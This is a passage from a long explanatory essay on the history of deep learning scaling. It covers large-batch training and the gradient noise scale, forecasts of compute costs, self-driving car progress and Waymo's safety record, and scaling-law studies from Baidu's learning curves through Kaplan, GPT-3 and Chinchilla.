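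Any method would have failed one of his tests, which was whether models with 1,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet were 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times. Capability has no natural unit for making this comparison, and even when loss keeps falling as a power law, a thousandfold increase in compute may cut it by less than a third.

### Whether a training run could use more chips

Piekniewski accepted that people could now train AlexNet in minutes instead of days. Some researchers had doubted that this kind of speed-up could go much further.

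A network learns in steps. At each step, the computer calculates for each training example in a batch how the parameters should change to reduce the error. This set of changes is the example's gradient. The computer then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters once. Different chips can work on different examples in a batch, but each step has to wait for the one before, so researchers need larger batches to use more chips at once.

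In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches containing a tenth of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. Accuracy on the training data was mostly similar, but accuracy on new data was lower with large batches for all six networks. The difference ranged from 0.2 points on handwritten digits to 5.3 points on a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

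Their explanation was that small batches help because their gradients are noisy. A network can reach a low training loss at a "sharp" minimum, where a slight change in the parameters raises the loss steeply, or at a "flat" one, where it barely affects the loss. Flat minima tend to work better on new data. Noise helps the network escape sharp minima, but large batches average most of the noise away. Keskar and colleagues measured how far the loss could rise within a small region around each solution, and found that the large-batch solutions were generally 10 to 100 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. Accuracy dropped once batches exceeded about 500 examples in one network and about 15,000 in another. If this limit was inherent, adding chips would soon have stopped helping.

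The gap in test accuracy between small and large batches turned out to depend mostly on the training settings. Ninety passes through 1.28 million photographs take 450,000 steps with batches of 256, but only about 14,000 with batches of 8,192. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) tried to close the gap by changing how long and how fast the network learns. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes evidence that the gap came from the small number of steps and disappeared when researchers adjusted for this.

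The same survey covers a remedy that Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook described in 2017. They increased the size of each training step in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up period of smaller steps. With this method, they trained on ImageNet in batches of up to 8,192 photographs without losing accuracy. In 2018, Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google retuned the settings for each batch size on a range of tasks. They found no evidence that larger batches made networks worse on new data, but the largest useful batch size varied enormously between tasks.

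### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained this variation with a quantity that anyone can measure during training. Let G be the average gradient over all the data. The gradients of single examples scatter around G, with a covariance matrix Σ. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides this covariance by B. If the matrix H describes how the loss curves, a step of size ε changes the loss on average by:

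−ε·|G|² + ½·ε²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the progress from moving in the right direction. The second is the penalty for moving too far, and noise makes it worse. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Choosing the best ε for each batch size gives:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. When B is much smaller, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, so twice as many chips finish the job in about half the time. When B is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing. Because H is expensive to calculate, McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction:

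B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average, or noise divided by signal. In practice, the two versions differed only by a small constant factor.

Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between time and compute. The number of steps determines the time, and the number of examples processed determines the compute.

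| Batch size relative to the noise scale | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that the derivation rests on assumptions that real networks do not satisfy, so their tests matter more. They measured the noise scale on eight tasks, including ImageNet, the billion-word language benchmark, Atari games and the video game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples on ImageNet to millions in Dota 2.

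Harder tasks allow larger batches because their examples have less in common. On an easy task, most examples produce similar gradients, so a small sample is enough to estimate the average. On a hard task, the gradients differ and partly cancel, so their average is small compared with their variation and takes many examples to estimate well. The noise scale also rises as the loss falls, because the network learns the common patterns first and its remaining mistakes vary more from one example to the next. Games add further noise, since luck affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which earlier moves led to it.

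Laboratories could therefore make good use of the most chips on difficult tasks and good models, where they most wanted to use more. McCandlish and colleagues also noted that researchers had for years trained on ImageNet and Atari with much smaller batches than necessary. Large batches often need careful tuning, so someone who tried one with the old settings could easily have decided that it did not work. A large useful batch lets a laboratory finish a big run sooner, but the noise scale does not predict how good the model will be.

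### Forecasts of unaffordable compute

The objection about cost was stronger. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little slowdown during the AI winters. Computing power per dollar grew at a similar rate, so the cost of a leading experiment stayed roughly the same. After 2012, compute grew much faster than prices fell, so leading experiments became more expensive.

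Carey calculated in July 2018 how long this trend could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He took $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, as the most a company could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that amount in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might spend $200 billion, which the trend would reach in 5 to 6 years. Even an unexpected thousandfold fall in the price of compute would let the trend last only about ten years.

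Carey stressed that these were upper bounds, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the chart was bad news for anyone hoping for rapid progress. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each increase had achieved less than they thought. The chart showed a 300,000-fold rise, or about 18 doublings. Growth at the pace of Moore's law would have produced a sevenfold rise, or just under three doublings, so someone who had assumed that pace would have overestimated the return on each doubling about sixfold. The faster growth would also be harder to sustain, so Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people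 usually see rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated the cost of future results. They collected 1,058 papers and plotted error against compute on several benchmarks. In theory, they argued, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute. At best, error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. The network has to grow in proportion to the data, so the compute grows by a factor of 4 × 4. On ImageNet, each halving of the error had taken published models about 500 times as much compute.

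"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" estimated that reducing ImageNet error from 11.5%, the rate at the time, to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. A second curve fitted the past results about as well but gave a cost of $10^19, a hundred million times more. The paper concluded that anyone was unlikely to pay either amount, and that deep learning would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

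Nobody has reached 5% error, probably because of the test's faulty labels rather than the price. The best models have stopped at about 8.7%, near the limit those labels set. The curves that Thompson and colleagues fitted assumed no irreducible error, so they gave a price for an error rate that more compute cannot reach. They also combined models with many different designs, and differences in compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet results, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a laboratory enlarged one good design.

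### What happened to compute and spending

The trend on OpenAI's chart broke long before it reached Carey's budget limits. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have been about 500 times bigger by May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. GPT-3 was one of the largest runs of its day, but it used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

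Language models kept improving anyway, because they had started far below the top of the chart. GPT-3 used about 41,000 times as much compute as the first Transformer had three years earlier. That comparison exaggerates the growth, since the first Transformer was a modest training run even for 2017. But language researchers could still increase their compute enormously without going far beyond what game-playing systems had already used. Garfinkel was right that growth at the top was unsustainable, but progress did not slow with it as he had expected.

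Training compute has kept growing fast since then, but more slowly than on the 2018 chart. The November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, within the range Carey assumed.

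The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost $490 million. Companies now disclose little, so there may have been larger runs. By Carey's calculation, a company following the trend would have reached about twice Grok 4's total by early 2022, at a cost of $20 billion. Carey correctly concluded that the trend had to end within ten years. Brockman's forecast was far too high, since it implied at least 1.6 × 10^28 operations by 2023, more than 30 times Grok 4's total.

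However, single training runs now account for a small part of total spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final training runs. Companies also need compute to serve their users. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

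Carey's $20 billion was a limit for a single experiment, so these totals don't contradict it directly. But he based it on the research budgets of the largest technology companies, and two much younger companies now spend more than that on compute, partly because they rent most of it and others pay for the equipment in advance. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year when it announced the plan. The lenders rely on its future lease payments, and Broadcom and Google, which gain from the business, have agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

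A newer version of Carey's calculation puts the limit a few years away. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's AI compute about threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world total at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for some years by taking a larger share. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three doublings would take it to nearly 8%, which Josh You thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

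The arithmetic is sound, as Carey's was. The date is less certain because it depends on estimates of each company's share and on how much investors will pay, an amount Carey's method underestimated. Still, You does not expect progress to stop at that point. Even if capital spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, and companies could still train better models with a fixed amount of compute.

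## Self-driving cars: slow progress read as a limit

Piekniewski's chart covered image classifiers, translation and games, but he wrote that "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation came from self-driving cars. The sceptics of 2018 were closest to being right about these cars. Companies had promised them within a year or two, but they came years late, in fewer places and from fewer companies than the promises implied.

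### Promises and failures in 2018

In January 2018, Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, said it was "confident in our ability to safely deploy self-driving cars in 2019", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows*. Tesla was already selling a self-driving option that a future software update would switch on. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States, but by May 2018, as Piekniewski pointed out, the drive was several months overdue. Musk had said in February that Tesla could have done it, but only with code specialised for one route. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the former Google self-driving project, was more cautious and thought it might be decades before self-driving cars were everywhere.

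In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. After reading the US accident investigators' preliminary report, Piekniewski objected that the software had spent seconds classifying the obstacle as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle, when the right response in every case was to avoid it. This is a serious criticism of Uber's design, but it has little bearing on whether larger networks or more training would make cars drive better.

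Piekniewski's third piece of evidence was data on disengagements, which occur when the human driver takes over or the system hands back control. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report every disengagement. He noted that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one, and that exponential progress was not visible in the miles between disengagements "for pretty much every big player".

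### Miles per disengagement

The table shows the average miles between disengagements for three companies. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from The Robot Report. Cruise's figures for other years are taken or derived from Claims Journal (2018), VentureBeat and, for 2020, The Robot Report. Each reporting year ends in November.

| Company | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
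| Waymo | | 5,595 | 11,017 | | |
| Cruise | about 56 | 1,254 | 5,205 | 12,221 | 28,520 |
| Zoox | | 283 | 1,923 | | |

Cruise's figure had risen 22-fold in the year before Piekniewski wrote, and it rose another 23-fold over the next three years. That growth was roughly exponential, so Piekniewski was wrong about what the reports showed. But he was right about how close the cars were. Cruise missed its 2019 date, and anyone who trusted the curve would have been too optimistic.

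Miles per disengagement is a poor measure because each company controlled most of what went into it. Companies chose where to drive. Waymo (2019) wrote that it looked for difficult places and that disengagements would occur whenever it entered new territory, so a company's number could get worse even as its cars improved. Companies also differed in what they counted, a problem raised in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Cruise went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. It attributed the jump to upgrades combined with "revamped testing procedures", which could have raised the number without any change in the cars.

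Some companies also drove too few miles to measure their disengagement rates precisely. Cruise's figure of 20,110 miles per disengagement is based on only 25 disengagements. Chance variation alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14,000 to 31,000 miles. Zoox's 2018 figure is based on 16 disengagements.

By early 2020, neither the companies nor the regulator defended disengagement numbers as a measure of progress. Waymo said they gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Two years earlier, Cruise had cited its rapid improvement on this measure as the reason for its confidence about 2019. A spokesman for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, said they were not meant for comparing companies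 or drawing broad conclusions about the technology.

### Driverless services

Companies gave up several of the best-funded programmes. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, shut down in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which calculated that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026. It did not reach a million by then, and in November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Growth had slowed from 25-fold in two years to about twofold in the next year and a half, which is still fast for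 a taxi service.

On its safety page, Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

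Waymo publishes the underlying data and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports. Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury to account for the 32% that are not reported to the police. It does not adjust the figure for serious-injury crashes, which if anything makes that comparison less favorable to Waymo. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

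An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The results varied widely by city, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they covered different years and different kinds of crash, but Waymo's overall percentage will not hold in every new city.

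Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars had safety problems in 2026. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, then gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Until then, it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

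Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to obey people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire fleet. Waymo had changed its software after the May incidents, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still developing a remedy.

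### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scaling laws known from language models also apply to part of the driving task. They trained transformers to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. The model receives five seconds of recorded positions and speeds, plus the road layout and traffic lights, and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It represents movement as a sequence of tokens, so its loss has the same form as a language model's.

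The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, which covered 5.6 million miles. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. For each level they found the best combination of model size and amount of data, then fitted how that combination changes with compute C:

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

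With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget, not how fast the loss falls. At a given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uninteresting, such as going straight. Piekniewski's view that compute is of little use without far more data holds fairly well for driving.

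The loss fell steadily with compute, roughly as a power law, but the points curved, and a formula with a constant floor fitted them much better. The floor could be the irreducible loss, since nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. It could also come from the experiment. Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples, and the simple scene description the model receives. An outsider who saw only the flattening could not tell which of these caused it.

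A model that predicts recorded driving well can still drive badly, because its own small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Earlier studies had often found that prediction scores and driving scores disagreed, so Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to steer a car in 30-second simulated scenarios. They counted a scenario as a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, in a curve much like the one for the loss.

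So better prediction meant better driving, at least in simulation. The measure rewards imitation of human drivers, and a car that waits too long counts as a failure, just like one that crashes. The models also received a finished description of their surroundings, so the study did not test object recognition, which Piekniewski blamed for Uber's failure. The compute range was little more than two orders of magnitude, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

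They also describe a smaller study in which another group found that its largest models overfitted, and warned against scaling beyond a certain point. That group used far less compute and did not disclose how much data it had. Like the flat results on Penn Treebank, the warning may be correct for the dataset it came from.

### How much of the progress came from compute

Very little of the evidence links training compute to Waymo's progress from test cars to a taxi service. The scaling study shows that compute improves one component in simulation. Its largest model was about the size of GPT-1, and Waymo was already giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week when the study appeared.

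Several other things changed or helped over the same years:

- **Experience.** In 2019, Waymo credited its improvement to more than 10 million miles on the road combined with more than 7 billion in simulation. Simulation takes compute, but it also takes engineers to build the scenarios.
- **Maps.** The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a constraint that Quartz (2026) lists among the limits of its safety data.
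- **Sensors.** Waymo relies on an extensive set of them, and the scaling study takes their output for granted.
- **Operations.** Waymo chooses its cities and roads, can suspend service in bad weather, and has remote staff who help cars that encounter problems. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving" for this reason.

To measure how much compute contributed to Waymo's success, someone would have to vary only the compute, keep the sensors, maps and operating area fixed, and measure failures on real roads. The simulation experiment comes closest to this. Until there is such a test, Waymo's success is weak evidence for scaling, just as the delays were weak evidence against it, because both probably depended mostly on factors outside the training run.

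### A wrong date and a wrong limit

A person who bet in May 2018 against driverless taxis arriving by 2019 or 2020 would have won nearly every bet. Piekniewski also concluded that the method was inadequate and that "a different paradigm is needed". Missed dates support the bet much better than they support this conclusion. They show that the people who set the dates underestimated the work, but a limit would mean that more work of the same kind will not be enough.

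Waymo's services are evidence against the stronger claim but do not fully refute it. The cars use deep learning within a large engineered system, on mapped roads and with human help. Nobody has shown that deep learning alone can drive anywhere a person can, which was the general solution Musk had in mind. Piekniewski proposed training systems to predict everything they will perceive, together with their actions. Waymo's researchers take a step in that direction by training a model to predict the movements of everyone nearby, but the model is a standard transformer.

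The dates slipped so far partly because safe driving depends on handling rare events. Suppose, as a simplification, that a car learns to handle a type of event after encountering it 100 times. It needs 100,000 miles to learn events that occur once every 1,000 miles, and 100 million miles to learn those that occur once every million. Between those two points, the share of miles it completes without failing rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%. This thousandfold gain in reliability would look like a plateau on a chart of average skill. Searching for hard cases and simulating them can shorten the process, but only if someone knows which cases to look for.

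Proving that a car is safe is slow for the same reason. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Even if a company's cars had no such crashes, they would need to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than human drivers. By the end of 2018, Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles in total.

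## The scaling-law experiments of 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, several groups measured the effect of scale while holding other factors fixed. They took one task and one family of models, varied model size and the amount of data over orders of magnitude, and measured the error on data kept out of training. Waymo's progress does not show how much compute contributed. Neither do the lists of ImageNet winners and Penn Treebank records, because each new entry usually differed from the last in design as well as size.

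### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, covered four areas: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They worked at Baidu, where Amodei had earlier watched speech networks improve with size. For each area, they followed the same procedure:

1. Choose a design that had recently given the best results on a large dataset.
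2. Divide the training data into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude.
3. For each portion, search for the model size that gives the lowest error on a fixed validation set.
4. Plot that lowest error against the amount of data.

This took about 50 years of graphics-processor time. The error followed a power law in all four areas, but the exponents differed widely. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

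| Task and measure | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, top-1 error | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language model predicting characters, loss | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Language model predicting words, loss | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |

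Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5, which would mean that halving the error takes four times the data, or 1, which would mean that it takes twice the data. Nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller.

Hestness and colleagues divided a full learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can only guess, and their image classifiers did no better than chance until they had about 25 photographs per category. In the second, the power-law region, each new example helps reduce the error. In the third, the curve flattens at the irreducible error, which wrong labels can raise. The researchers reached this third region only on toy problems.

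Hestness and colleagues did find some curves that flattened for other reasons. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. The word-prediction curve began to bend at 10% of the billion-word benchmark. The researchers treated this bend as a sign that something was wrong with the training, whereas someone who expected a plateau would have had little reason to try to fix it. Increasing the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, usually closed much of the gap to the trend.

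The paper was available throughout 2018 and seems to have changed few minds. There is little direct evidence about why, but its contents suggest some reasons. Its general conclusion was hardly new, since Hestness and colleagues wrote that people already widely believed more data and larger models should help. A power law also fits Chollet's "diminishing returns". And the results for language, where scale later mattered most, looked discouraging. The word models had used at most about 0.4 billion words, and halving their loss would take roughly 15 trillion, if the trend held that far.

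The horizontal axis also showed data rather than compute, and three of the four tasks needed data that people had labelled, translated or transcribed. A reader could reasonably conclude that progress would be predictable but unaffordable. Hestness and colleagues had already run out of memory on their largest tests, and their longest runs took six weeks. They also had no demonstration of what a language model with a much lower loss could do.

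One of their conclusions was too strong. Changing a model's design shifted the curve up or down but left the exponent almost unchanged, so they suggested that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold. But for language, they had compared only recurrent networks with each other, and later comparisons of LSTMs with Transformers found different slopes.

### One formula for data and model size

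Hestness and colleagues had to search for the best model at every scale, which is expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a formula that would make the search unnecessary. They varied the number of parameters, m, and the number of training examples, n, together. Outside the region of guessing, the error fitted this well:

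error = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the irreducible error. They added a factor that levels off at the error rate of a random guess so that the formula also covers very small models and datasets.

Under this formula, a curve can flatten well above the irreducible error. Suppose the data term is 0.20, the model term is 0.02 and the irreducible error c is 0.10, for a total of 0.32. An infinitely large network would remove only the 0.02. If α is 0.3, doubling the data would cut the data term to about 0.16, a reduction almost twice as large. A researcher who enlarged a network in 2017 using only ImageNet's own photographs was in roughly this position.

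Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on nine datasets, including Penn Treebank, where they used the LSTM designed by Merity and colleagues. They also tried to predict the performance of large models from that of small ones. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the photographs. Its predictions for larger combinations of network and dataset were off by 4.5% on average. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 100 million words, the average error was 0.5%.

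The experiments were small. The largest language model had 41 million parameters, and all the training settings stayed fixed as the models grew. But a forecast that could have failed is better evidence than a line fitted to results that are already known.

### Kaplan's three power laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported similar measurements over a far wider range. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, drawn from an enlarged version of the dataset used to train GPT-2. Some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

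They found a separate power law for each of three quantities, valid when the other two were not holding the model back:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Tokens of text: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Training compute in petaflop/s-days: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The loss fell by 16% with ten times the parameters, 20% with ten times the text, and 11% with ten times the compute. The compute figure applies when the model is the best size for its budget. None of the three laws has an irreducible term. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the curves must eventually level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

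The shape of the network made surprisingly little difference. A Transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. This suggested that rearranging layers would bring little progress. It also made the loss easier to predict, because the parameter count alone was nearly enough to forecast it.

That simplicity depended on leaving the embedding parameters, which hold the vectors for the vocabulary, out of the parameter count. Models with different numbers of layers seemed to follow different curves when the embedding parameters were included, but nearly all the points fell on one line when they were left out.

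They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on. This loss was slightly higher than the loss on web text, but fell in parallel with it. The models were therefore learning more than the patterns peculiar to one dataset. The suspicion that models learned only such patterns had been partly justified for ImageNet.

Kaplan and colleagues then used their fits to advise on how to spend a given amount of compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6·N·D, and a larger model leaves less compute for text. They found that larger models learn more from each token. The best plan was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model almost to the end, this used 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less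 compute for the same loss. As budgets grow, the plan puts most of the increase into size:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to conflict with the exponents, because the exponent for text was larger than the one for model size, so increasing text reduces the loss faster than increasing size.

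Kaplan and colleagues noticed a related contradiction. If text grows only as C^0.27, then under the law for text the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but under the law for compute it falls as C^(−0.05). The two forecasts must eventually conflict, and they estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in scale. They suggested, among other things, that language models might by then have learned everything reliable that text contains. It was also possible that something in the advice was wrong.

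### GPT-3 as a test of the forecast

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3 four months later. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest had over a hundred times as many parameters as any model in Kaplan's experiments. They explicitly followed Kaplan's advice to train much larger models on much less text than was usual.

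The loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. On Penn Treebank, which none of these models had trained on, perplexity fell from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5, a reduction in loss of 0.56 nats. This result contradicted any forecast that the curve was about to flatten in 2020.

One such claim concerned LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to get it right. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had noted that doubling the size of the best model gained only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76.2%, up from the previous record of 68.0%.

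GPT-3 scored 86.4% when Brown and colleagues showed it some completed examples first. Some of the gain came from the format, because the examples made clear that the answer is exactly one word. But the format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points while raising GPT-3's by 10, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have dropped it.

GPT-3 still did badly on some reading tests and some tests of inference between sentences, even though its loss had improved. The scaling law had correctly forecast the average next-token loss, but nobody had a comparable forecast for particular skills.

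Gwern mistakenly expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters because gains had seemed to shrink across a series of large models from several companies, including Google's T5, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's Turing-NLG. These models differed in design, training text and purpose as well as size, so comparing them, like comparing ImageNet winners, did not isolate the effect of size. The controlled curves predicted that effect more accurately.

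After GPT-3, Gwern argued for the "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it at once. Gwern contrasted this with the view attributed to DeepMind, that people must first invent the separate algorithms general intelligence needs and can then scale up each one.

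The scaling laws support only part of the strong hypothesis. They show that prediction keeps improving with scale, and GPT-3 showed that some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, come with that improvement. But the laws do not predict whether every ability will appear, or at what loss. Gwern acknowledged having found the argument hard to believe in advance, because the amount of text or the model size required might have turned out to be absurdly large.

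Gwern also wrote that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful to build, for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. This followed from the scaling curves available at the time. Two years later, DeepMind showed that existing models were already too large for the compute used to train them.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revisited Kaplan's question of how large a model should be for a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size in three ways.

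In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. For every amount of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss and noted its size. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss traces a valley with the best size at the bottom. In the third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

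L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the basic form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited text. To find the best division of a budget, substitute D = C/(6N) and look for the N at which a slightly larger model would gain as much from the first penalty as it loses on the second. The result is:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

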